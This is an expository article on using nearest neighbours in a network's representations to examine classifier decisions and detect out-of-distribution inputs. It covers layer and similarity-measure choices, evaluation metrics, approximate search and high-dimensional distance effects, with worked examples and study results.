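# Nearest neighbours as a view of a classifier's decisions, and where they fail on unfamiliar inputs

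## What a decision boundary is and what neighbours can show about it

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. Neural networks, the usual classifiers for images and text today, learn this function from labelled training examples, so nobody writes down the rule they follow. One way to examine a trained network is to take an input, find the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's own, and look at their labels and distances. Researchers use these nearest neighbours to understand which inputs a model groups together and to detect inputs that have little in common with any training example.

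### From an input to a label

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a typical image network, in which early layers respond to shapes and colours, later ones respond to parts of objects, and the last one gives the prediction. The list that a layer outputs for an input is the input's representation at that layer (also called its features or embedding). A representation of 512 numbers, for example, is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can measure how far apart two photographs are at a given layer, and this distance can differ from layer to layer.

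The end of the network produces one score per class, a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the outputs are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by five raises the top output to 0.993 without changing the order of the classes. Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between logits, through an exponential, and its formula has no term for the training data.

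A class's decision region is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes, which for a network are the points where the two largest logits tie. The boundary is a curve in two dimensions and a surface, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, in more. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer, so the boundary between two classes is flat at that layer, but the same boundary can have many folds in pixel space.

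Decision boundaries also tend to run through regions with few training examples, so those few examples largely determine where the boundary lies. Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, took three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found the three nearest training images for each test image. The further away the neighbours were, the fewer of them shared the test image's class, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.49. The effect is modest, though. For one network, the average distance to the neighbours was 3.99 for correctly classified images and 4.10 for misclassified ones, a gap far too small to separate right answers from wrong ones by distance alone.

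### The nearest-neighbour rule

The k-nearest-neighbour rule is itself a classifier, and a much older one. It stores the labelled training examples. For a new input, it finds the k stored examples closest to it under a chosen similarity measure, such as straight-line distance, and outputs their most common label.

Seven labelled points on a plane are enough to draw a decision boundary. Four points of class A are at the corners of a square: (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2). The point in the middle, at (1,1), is labelled B, perhaps by mistake, and two more B points are to the right, at (6,0) and (6,2).

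With k = 1, every location takes the label of the closest point. The boundary has two separate parts. One is a vertical line at x = 4, halfway between the square and the Bs on the right. The other is a small diamond around the lone B, with its tips at (1,0), (2,1), (1,2) and (0,1). The rule outputs B inside the diamond and A in the area around it.

With k = 3 the diamond disappears, because even a query placed exactly on the lone B has two As among its three nearest points and is labelled A. At the height of the square, the line at x = 4 stays where it was, but higher up it bends to the left. At (3.9, 4), for example, the three nearest points are the A at (2,2), the B at (6,2) and the lone B, so the rule outputs B. A larger k reduces the influence of single odd examples nearby but lets more distant examples affect the result.

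Cover and Hart (1967) proved in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* that, with unlimited training data, the one-neighbour rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule, which is the reason to take so simple a rule seriously. For two classes the limit is 2R(1 − R), where R is the best possible error rate, so if the best possible rule errs 5% of the time, the one-neighbour rule errs at most 9.5% of the time. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave short proofs that the result holds without the original conditions on how the data are distributed. It still requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the stored ones, so it implies nothing about inputs from elsewhere.

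Running the nearest-neighbour rule on a network's representations instead of raw pixels produces a second classifier, whose boundary need not match the network's own. Schneider replaced a network's output with the average output for the nearest training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 44.8% for one network and rose from 57.7% to 58.6% for another. So neighbours show which training images the network places near an input, but not exactly where the network's boundary lies. Finding that requires querying the network.

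### Why every input gets a class

A standard classifier cannot decline to label an input. Some logit is always the largest, so every possible input falls in a decision region or on a boundary, including static, blank frames and pictures of things outside the class list. Papernot and Frosst point out in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that developers deploy models with little validation of inputs, which amounts to expecting a correct label for anything that fits the input layer. The nearest-neighbour rule also labels every input, however far it is from the data. In the seven-point example, the two nearest points to a query at (1000, 1) are the right-hand Bs, which agree perfectly on the label even though they are 994 units away.

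Softmax confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a search to produce images that no human could recognise but that networks of the time classified with 99.99% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91% without any search.

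*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this high confidence is unavoidable for a very common family of networks. These networks use ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The proof starts from the known fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided cells, and that within each cell every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the cells are convex and finite in number, a straight path away from the origin must eventually enter a cell that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of all the others without limit, and softmax confidence tends to 1.

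This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a cell. A normally trained network would almost always meet this condition. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, because the gaps between logits still grow without limit.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and inputs therefore cannot move indefinitely far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), they had to multiply random noise by a median factor of 8.1 to bring the network's confidence to 99.9%. After they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of these images still received a confidence above 95%. Confidence averaged 82.5% on unscaled noise, compared with 94.9% on the network's own test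 images.

They contrast this with an older design, the radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade, the logits approach zero, and confidence falls to an even split between the classes. A score based on distance to the training data can therefore reflect how far an input is from that data, which the softmax confidence of a ReLU network cannot do. This is a good part of the reason to consult neighbours. However, the guarantee applies to distance between raw inputs. Neighbours in a representation depend on where the network places the input, and it may well place a strange input right beside ordinary ones.

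### Three questions that neighbours are asked to answer

People consult neighbours with different questions in mind, and a good answer to one of them may be no answer to another.

Neighbours are direct evidence of which inputs the model treats as alike at the chosen layer and under the chosen similarity measure. If a photograph of a husky has photographs of wolves as its neighbours, the network represents the two similarly at that layer.

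Papernot and McDaniel offer neighbours as explanations by example of why a model made a prediction, and a human can read them that way. But an ordinary network classifies an input by applying fixed weights, without looking up its training examples. Suppose that all the neighbours of a dog photograph are dogs on grass. The prediction could depend on the dog or on the grass, and the neighbours fit both explanations equally well. Schneider's method is an exception because it mixes the outputs for three neighbours into the final prediction, with a default weight of 4% each, so the neighbours cause a known part of the result.

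The neighbours' labels are not enough to tell whether an input resembles the training data. The neighbours at 994 units were all Bs, but their agreement was no sign that the input was familiar. Judging familiarity requires checking whether the neighbours are unusually far away compared with those of ordinary inputs, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions the distances may differ too little to tell.

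Conversely, a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 can lie close to many training examples whose labels are split. Papernot and McDaniel similarly note that when a network gives two classes equal probability, it may be extrapolating beyond its training data, or the input may be ambiguous. Anyone acting on this output would want to know which, because more training data might fix the extrapolation but would do little for a badly written 4.

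An input is non-conforming when its neighbours support the predicted class less well than the neighbours of ordinary held-out examples do. Papernot and McDaniel count the neighbours whose label differs from the prediction and use conformal prediction, a statistical framework, to compare that count with the counts for held-out examples. The ambiguous digit is non-conforming even though it comes from a familiar source, while an input from an unfamiliar source is conforming if all its neighbours carry the predicted label.

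### Near, far and how to keep score

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source and often belongs to a class that the training data did not contain. Researchers often simulate OOD inputs with a second dataset that shares no classes with the training data, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*.

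The usual definition thus depends more on labels than on appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class. A detector that flags the photograph raises a false alarm under the benchmark's rules, even if the person running the system would have welcomed the warning.

OOD inputs are "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" otherwise. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in what they depict, and far-OOD data as also differing visibly in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain photographs of other objects. The far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025),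 a survey, uses much the same division.

The line between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs is harder to draw for ImageNet, because few inputs are clearly unlike all of its 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This makes it partly a matter of definition that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet, whereas on CIFAR-10 it is a finding.

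An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They retrained their CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise and on small adversarial changes to noise. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100.

Two numbers summarise most results in this field. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as one half (Wang and Xiao, 2026, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ordinary when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower values are better.

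Suppose we score ten inputs, each by its distance to its neighbours. The five in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the five out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs score 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

- **AUROC.** There are 25 ways to pair an OOD input with an in-distribution one. The OOD input scoring 5 beats four of its five opponents. The one scoring 7 beats four and ties with the fifth, and the other three beat everything. That makes 23.5 out of 25, or 0.94.
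- **FPR95.** With only five in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five, so the threshold has to sit at 7. Two of the five OOD inputs score 7 or less and get through: 40%.

The same detector looks excellent by AUROC and poor by FPR95 because a single ordinary input scored 7. If that input had scored 4.5, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be zero. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can also be high when a classifier is very confident on unfamiliar inputs. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% still had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling noise from digits, because most real digits scored even higher.

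Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers differ in which inputs they treat as the positive class. This choice does not affect AUROC. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses FPR95 as defined here, as do Sun and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

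Softmax confidence is the baseline that a neighbour-based detector has to beat. Sun and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network against five OOD datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.909 and an FPR95 of 57.7%, meaning that it accepted more than half of the OOD images as in-distribution. *AOE* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 48.2% for near-OOD images and 31.7% for far-OOD images, but it follows the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol and so presumably uses that protocol's reversed convention for FPR95.

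## Choosing the layer, the similarity measure and the number of neighbours

Looking up an input's neighbours requires choosing which representation to search in, how to compare two representations and how many neighbours to keep. The same photograph can get quite different neighbours under different settings, so a list of neighbours means little without the settings that produced it. These choices also matter in practice because, as *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, a user who cannot understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

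### Where to search

The most obvious place to search is the raw input. Two photographs are close in pixel space when they have similar colours in the same places, so a white dog on a lawn may be closer to a white van on a lawn than to a black dog indoors. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) trained an image generator to produce pictures close to real ones in pixel space. It produced realistic handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, and they think the most likely reason is that pixel distance does not capture what the images depict. For text, the equivalent is comparing the words themselves. BM25, a formula from search engines, gives two texts a high score if they share words, especially rare ones.

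Neighbours in the raw input space are the same for every model. They can serve as a baseline, but they do not show how a model groups inputs.

The meaning of "similar" changes with depth in the network. Neighbours in an image network's early layers tend to share colours and simple shapes, while those in the last hidden layer mostly share a class. Searching so late can make it hard to tell members of a class apart. Schneider argues that a large enough network fits its training data almost perfectly, so that by the very end all members of a class have nearly the same output.

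His measurements fit this. On CIFAR-100, mixing the neighbours' outputs into the prediction raised one network's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when he searched for neighbours just before the final layer, and by 1.7 points at the fourth-last convolutional layer. A second network gained 0.7 points just before the final layer and 1.9 points before its last block of layers. The gains are small, and they are in accuracy rather than in detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they are a reason to try a somewhat earlier layer as well as the last one.

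One can also search for neighbours among the logits, which are the class scores. Two inputs are then neighbours if the network gives them similar scores across all classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) illustrates this with a picture of clothing that a digit classifier labelled 2. Its score for 2 was fairly ordinary for a 2, but unusual in combination with its scores for 0 and 8. For an ordinary network trained on 5,000 digits, the distance to neighbours among the logits separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.834 for the largest logit alone. But a ten-class classifier has only ten logits, so anything about the input that does not affect a class score is lost.

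### How thoroughly a layer mixes the classes

Frosst and colleagues compare layers with a single number, the soft nearest neighbour loss, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced in 2007. Take a batch of b examples with representations x₁, x₂, … and labels y₁, y₂, …. For each example i, imagine drawing another example at random, with a much higher probability for nearby examples than for distant ones. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the drawn example has the same label as i:

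loss = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance, and the temperature T sets how quickly the probability falls as distance grows. Suppose example i has one other example of its own class at distance 1 and one of another class at distance 2. With T = 1 their weights are about 0.368 and 0.018, so the draw has the right label with probability 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the two examples swap places, the loss is 3.05. With T = 100 the distances hardly matter, and the loss is about 0.7 either way. Frosst and colleagues avoid setting T by hand by using the value that gives the lowest loss.

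A high loss means that the layer mixes the classes, which is called entanglement. The loss can be low even when a class forms several separate clusters.

Frosst and colleagues tracked the loss through the last block of a residual network (a common image architecture) during training on CIFAR-10. At first every layer in the block separated the classes. Then the classes began to mix again in every layer except the last, where they continued to separate. The researchers take this as a sign that the lower layers were finding features that several classes share.

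Frosst and colleagues rewarded a network for mixing classes in its hidden layers rather than separating them, while the usual training loss still required it to separate them at the output. Average test accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on handwritten digits, from 90.25% to 91.06% on pictures of clothing, and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. An automated search that could either encourage or discourage mixing on CIFAR-10 ended up encouraging it strongly.

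They attribute this small gain to reduced overfitting, because mixing makes the network group inputs by properties other than class. They deliberately left out dropout and other standard remedies for overfitting, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if those were used too.

Disagreement among the neighbours in a middle layer may therefore be normal. It is a warning only if the neighbours of ordinary inputs agree more at the same layer. Frosst and colleagues also found that encouraging classes to mix made unfamiliar inputs stand out more. A network trained normally on house numbers placed CIFAR-10 images among its digit classes, whereas the network trained to mix classes put them in a cluster of their own. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the logits, and such plots can distort distances.

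### Formulas for similarity

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two representations a and b:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It divides the dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbours, even in two dimensions. Suppose the query is (1,1) and the stored points are (3,3) and (1,0). The point (1,0) is nearest by Euclidean distance, at 1 compared with 2.83 for (3,3). But (3,3) is nearest by cosine similarity, because it lies in the same direction as the query and has a cosine of 1, while (1,0) is 45 degrees away and has a cosine of 0.71.

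The disagreement disappears once we divide every vector by its own length. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

When vectors are scaled to unit length, the Euclidean distance between them falls as their cosine similarity rises, so both measures rank the neighbours in the same order. In the example, scaling puts (3,3) at distance 0 from the query and (1,0) at distance 0.77. Many systems therefore scale first and then use Euclidean distance. Scaling can also make a large difference to OOD detection.

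Schneider compared the two measures without this scaling. On CIFAR-100, choosing neighbours by cosine similarity raised the accuracy of his two networks by 1.7 and 1.0 points, while choosing them by Euclidean distance raised it by 0.6 and 0.4. He attributes the difference to sparse data (50,000 images in at least 512 dimensions) and expects Euclidean distance to work better with larger training sets.

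The plain dot product is a third option, but it is risky because a long enough vector can outscore almost any other. For the query (1,1), a stored point at (3,3) scores 6, while one at (10,0) scores 10 despite pointing 45 degrees away from the query.

Mahalanobis distance takes into account that some directions vary more than others in the training data:

D(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − b))

S is the covariance matrix of the training representations, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the first number has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, a gap of 3 in the first counts as 1, while the same gap in the second counts as 3. S is hard to estimate from a small training set because, for representations of 512 numbers, it has 131,328 distinct entries. Raina and Schmah, who worked with at most 5,000 training examples,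 chose Euclidean distance for its simplicity.

Gradient-based similarity compares two examples by how training on one would change the loss on the other. The gradient g(z) of an example z lists how much the loss on z would change with each of the network's weights. A small training step of size η to reduce the loss on z′ changes the weights by −η g(z′), which changes the loss on z by approximately −η g(z)·g(z′). A positive dot product therefore means learning from z′ also reduces the loss on z.

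Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives a cosine version. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing z′ and retraining. They use g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z′), where H describes the curvature of the training loss. All these measures take a lot of computation because a gradient has one entry for every weight. They also need a label for the test input, usually the one the model predicted.

### Testing the measures against each other

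*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) sets three minimum requirements for a similarity measure and checks fourteen measures against them. The tests used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with both neural networks and logistic regression models.

The randomisation test checks whether the neighbours depend on the model. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, first with a trained model and then with an untrained one. A similarity measure failed if the two rankings were very similar. In the identical class test, the nearest training example must have the label that the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model on these, and checked whether the nearest example came from the same original class as the test input.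 For example, if cats and frogs were both labelled "animal", a frog would fail the test as the nearest example to a cat.

The main results are below. The last two columns give the average share of test inputs that passed.

| Measure | Computed on | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance | last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
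| Euclidean distance | all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine | raw input | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine | last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine | all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product | last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product | loss gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine | loss gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
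| Influence function | loss gradients | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both class tests, notes that a method that picks training examples at random would score one divided by the number of classes on either test. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that is 0.1.

At the last hidden layer, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity work about equally well, but the dot product does much worse than both. Hanawa and colleagues traced the problem to a few training examples with extremely long gradients. Dot-product measures repeatedly ranked these examples as neighbours, whatever the class of the test input. A training example that is a neighbour of unusually many inputs is called a hub. Cosine similarity cancels length and did not have this problem.

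In the subclass column, however, the last hidden layer did no better than the raw input. Including the earlier layers helped, as expected if the last hidden layer discards differences within a class. But the all-layer measures failed the randomisation test, because on some datasets their rankings barely changed when the model was untrained. The subclass scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 0.2 for most of the better measures, so gradient cosine's small lead over all-layer cosine is weak evidence that it is the better measure.

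Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, the only measure that did well on every test. Its near-perfect score on the class test deserves some suspicion, because the measure is calculated using both examples' labels and tends to be higher when they match. They show that, for a linear model, gradient cosine equals the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors, where the error is the softmax output minus a vector with a 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose one example has outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first label, so its error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The error cosine is 0.89 with another example that has the first label and an error of (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3), but −0.84 with one that has the second label and an error of (0.3, −0.4, 0.1).

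A similarity measure that nearly always returns neighbours with the predicted label is fine for finding examples that support a prediction, but it is seriously limited as a warning because it leaves almost no disagreement to detect. Cosine or Euclidean distance on a hidden layer does not use the labels to find neighbours, so the labels remain available as evidence.

### What language models add

Recent comparisons come mostly from training-data attribution, the attempt to trace a language model's output to the training texts responsible for it. Similarity between hidden representations is a baseline that takes little compute. A language model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher also has to choose which numbers to compare, for example the last token's list or an average over the whole text.

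In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well each method found them, given a few other unsafe examples. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the cosine of hidden representations scored 0.989, gradient cosine 0.567 and the gradient dot product 0.371. Cosine again beat the dot product for gradients, but both scored far below the cosine of hidden representations.

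The score for representations fell from 0.989 to 0.585 when Jiao and colleagues added harmless examples in which the model refuses a toxic request. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples in style and topic, and the similarity measure failed to distinguish the two. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to detect harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

On a different task, finding the training texts behind a fact, gradient cosine placed 49% of the relevant texts in its top 50 on a small model, compared with 38% for hidden representations. On the 8-billion-weight model, the two tied at about 63%. Hanawa and colleagues' case for cosine over the dot product has held up well, but whether gradients, which they preferred, do better depends on the task and the model.

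Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the neighbours chosen by twelve methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. They applied the methods to seven language models fine-tuned on five datasets, then tried to predict from one method's scores which of two training texts another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when word overlap was paired with embedding models.

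They also read the five nearest neighbours of selected texts under four of the methods. BM25 often matched texts because they shared a prompt template. The other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date. These share no topic, but both are standard responses unrelated to solving a task. Someone who expects "similar" to mean "about the same subject" would misread both kinds of grouping, though neither is wrong.

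A close neighbour also may not have influenced the output. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) retrained a language model on 100 random subsets of its training data and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. Predictions from earlier representation-based methods correlated poorly with the actual effects, and a representation trained specifically for this task did best.

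Influence functions are designed to predict such effects, but they also have problems. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reported somewhat more positive results after retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. The examples rated as influential were relevant on average, though they did not always have the property in question.

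### How many neighbours

Raising k keeps the existing neighbours and adds others at least as far away, so the distance to the k-th neighbour grows or stays the same.

As in the seven-point example, a small k gives odd examples more influence. Suppose 10% of training labels are wrong at random and all the nearby examples truly belong to one class. With k = 1, the neighbour's label is wrong 10% of the time. With k = 5, most of the neighbours' labels are wrong less than 1% of the time. A small k also makes the measure of agreement coarse, since with k = 3 the fraction of neighbours that agree can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With k = 1, one odd training example can make a strange input seem familiar.

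With a large k, the neighbours may no longer be local. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with k = 1,000 at least half the neighbours must come from other classes, even for a typical input. This happens at a much smaller k for rare classes. If a class has 20 training examples and k is 50, agreement on that class cannot exceed 0.4, and a detector with one fixed cut-off for all classes might flag every input from that class.

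Schneider found the largest gains with a single neighbour. On CIFAR-100, one of his networks reached 52.7% accuracy with k = 1 and 51.9% with k = 8, and the other reached 58.7% and 58.2%. On CIFAR-10, the choice of k made almost no difference. He explains that in a sparse space each additional neighbour is less similar and more likely to belong to another class. The neighbours have only a small weight in his method, which limits the damage one bad neighbour can do. A detector that relies on neighbours alone lacks this protection, so it has more reason to use a larger k.

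### Exact and approximate search

An exact search compares the query with every stored example, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the training set. For 50,000 images with 512 numbers each, a query takes about 26 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. With 2,048 numbers for each, a query takes 2.6 billion multiplications and the stored representations fill about 10 gigabytes. Searching several layers multiplies both the computation and the storage.

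Faiss is a widely used open-source search library from Meta. *The Faiss library* (2024) describes two main ways to reduce the time and memory a search needs: compressing the stored vectors and searching only some of them. Both lose some accuracy, and *Optimizing Domain-Specific Image Retrieval* (2024) notes that users have to choose the index type and settings by hand to get a good balance between accuracy and resource use.

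Locality-sensitive hashing is a form of compression that gives similar vectors similar codes. A common version draws random planes through the origin and uses one bit per plane to record which side the vector is on. Two vectors at an angle of 45 degrees differ in a quarter of their bits on average, because a random plane separates them with probability 45/180. *Unfolded Self-Reconstruction LSH* (2023) explains that the hashing index in Faiss compares the query's code with every stored code, which is fast because a computer can compare many bits at once.

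Short codes are unreliable for comparing vectors at similar angles to the query. With 64 bits, a vector at 45 degrees differs from the query in 16 bits on average and a vector at 50 degrees in about 18, but each count varies by three or four by chance, so the farther vector often appears closer. The codes also record only direction, so they cannot distinguish (1,1) from (3,3). They suit cosine similarity but not Euclidean distance between vectors of different lengths.

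The alternative is to divide the space into cells and search only the cells near the query. *Online Search Tool for Graphical Patterns in Electronic Band Structures* (2017) describes a physics search engine that does this with the library Annoy. Such an index can miss a true neighbour that lies just across the border of an unsearched cell. The user can have it check more candidates, which reduces the number of missed neighbours but slows the search.

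An index that skips cells but computes exact distances to the candidates it checks never underestimates the distance to the k-th neighbour. Its errors can therefore make familiar inputs look unfamiliar and cause false alarms. Compressed vectors can produce errors in either direction, so they may also make a strange input look closer to the training data than it is. Comparing the index's results with an exact search on a few hundred held-out inputs shows how many true neighbours it misses. When the training set is small enough for exact search, there is little reason to use either shortcut.

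## Checking that distances mean something in many dimensions

A search for the nearest training example always finds one, even when every other example is almost as close. Such similar distances are rare in two or three dimensions, but they can occur for nearly every input in a hidden layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A neighbour that is barely closer than a random example is poor evidence about the classifier's decision. Whether the distances are this similar depends on how the data are arranged, so it is worth checking them before interpreting the neighbours.

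### When the nearest point is almost as far away as the farthest

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a condition under which near and far become indistinguishable. Fix the number of data points, let m be the number of dimensions, and let D be the distance from a random query to a random data point. The condition is that, for some positive constant p,

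Var(D^p / E[D^p]) → 0 as m grows

E stands for the average and Var for the variance. With p = 1, the condition means that distances vary less and less in proportion to their average. It then follows that, for any margin ε > 0,

P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min) → 1

D_min and D_max are the distances from the query to its nearest and farthest data points. With enough dimensions, D_max is almost certainly no more than 1% larger than D_min, and the same is true for any smaller margin.

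The proof starts from the fact that, under the condition, every distance divided by a typical distance tends to 1. Because the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest of these ratios also tend to 1, and so does the largest divided by the smallest. The result may fail if the dataset grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because some points could then stay close to every query, but no real dataset is that large.

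Random points in a unit cube meet the condition, and we can calculate how much the distances between them vary. If two points have independent coordinates, uniform between 0 and 1, their squared difference in one coordinate has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. Over m coordinates, the squared distance has a mean of m/6 and a variance of 7m/180, so its standard deviation is about 1.18/√m of its mean. Taking the square root roughly halves a small relative spread, so the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.59/√m of its mean. That is about 6% at 100 dimensions and 1.3% at 2,048.

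The average distance grows from 4.1 to 18.5 between those two sizes, while the standard deviation stays at about 0.24. In 2,048 dimensions, the nearest of 50,000 random points is therefore only about 5% closer to a query than the average point.

Much of the contrast between near and far points is lost within the first 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniform points and 1,000 queries. The farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Correlation between the coordinates did not necessarily preserve the contrast. In one simulation, every coordinate was correlated with every other and each new one varied more than the last, but the results were almost the same as with independent coordinates.

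### A small volume with long edges

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate the problem with a different calculation. Suppose 50,000 points are spread uniformly over the unit cube in 2,048 dimensions. How large a smaller cube do we need if we expect it to hold ten of them? Its volume has to be 10/50,000, or 0.0002, so its edge has to be

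0.0002^(1/2048) ≈ 0.996

The same volume requires an edge of 0.014 in two dimensions and 0.43 in ten.

The edge is nearly full length because the volume is the product of 2,048 edges. Shortening each edge by 0.4% removes very little in any one direction, but 0.996 multiplied by itself 2,048 times is almost zero. Ghosal and colleagues describe the small cube as covering the entire feature space. It nearly spans the full range of each coordinate, but it contains only 0.02% of the volume. Ten points in such a cube are unusually close to each other overall, yet they can differ by almost the full range in any single coordinate. They are close because small differences in closeness add up over many coordinates, and this need not reflect any shared property that a person would recognise.

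### Why a network's representations can escape

Points spread uniformly in a cube are close to the worst case. Beyer and colleagues also described data for which the condition fails and neighbours stay meaningful. If all the points and queries lie on a straight line, neighbours are as meaningful with a thousand coordinates as with one. In a simulation with points on a plane, the contrast between near and far points stayed at its two-dimensional level as the number of coordinates rose to 100.

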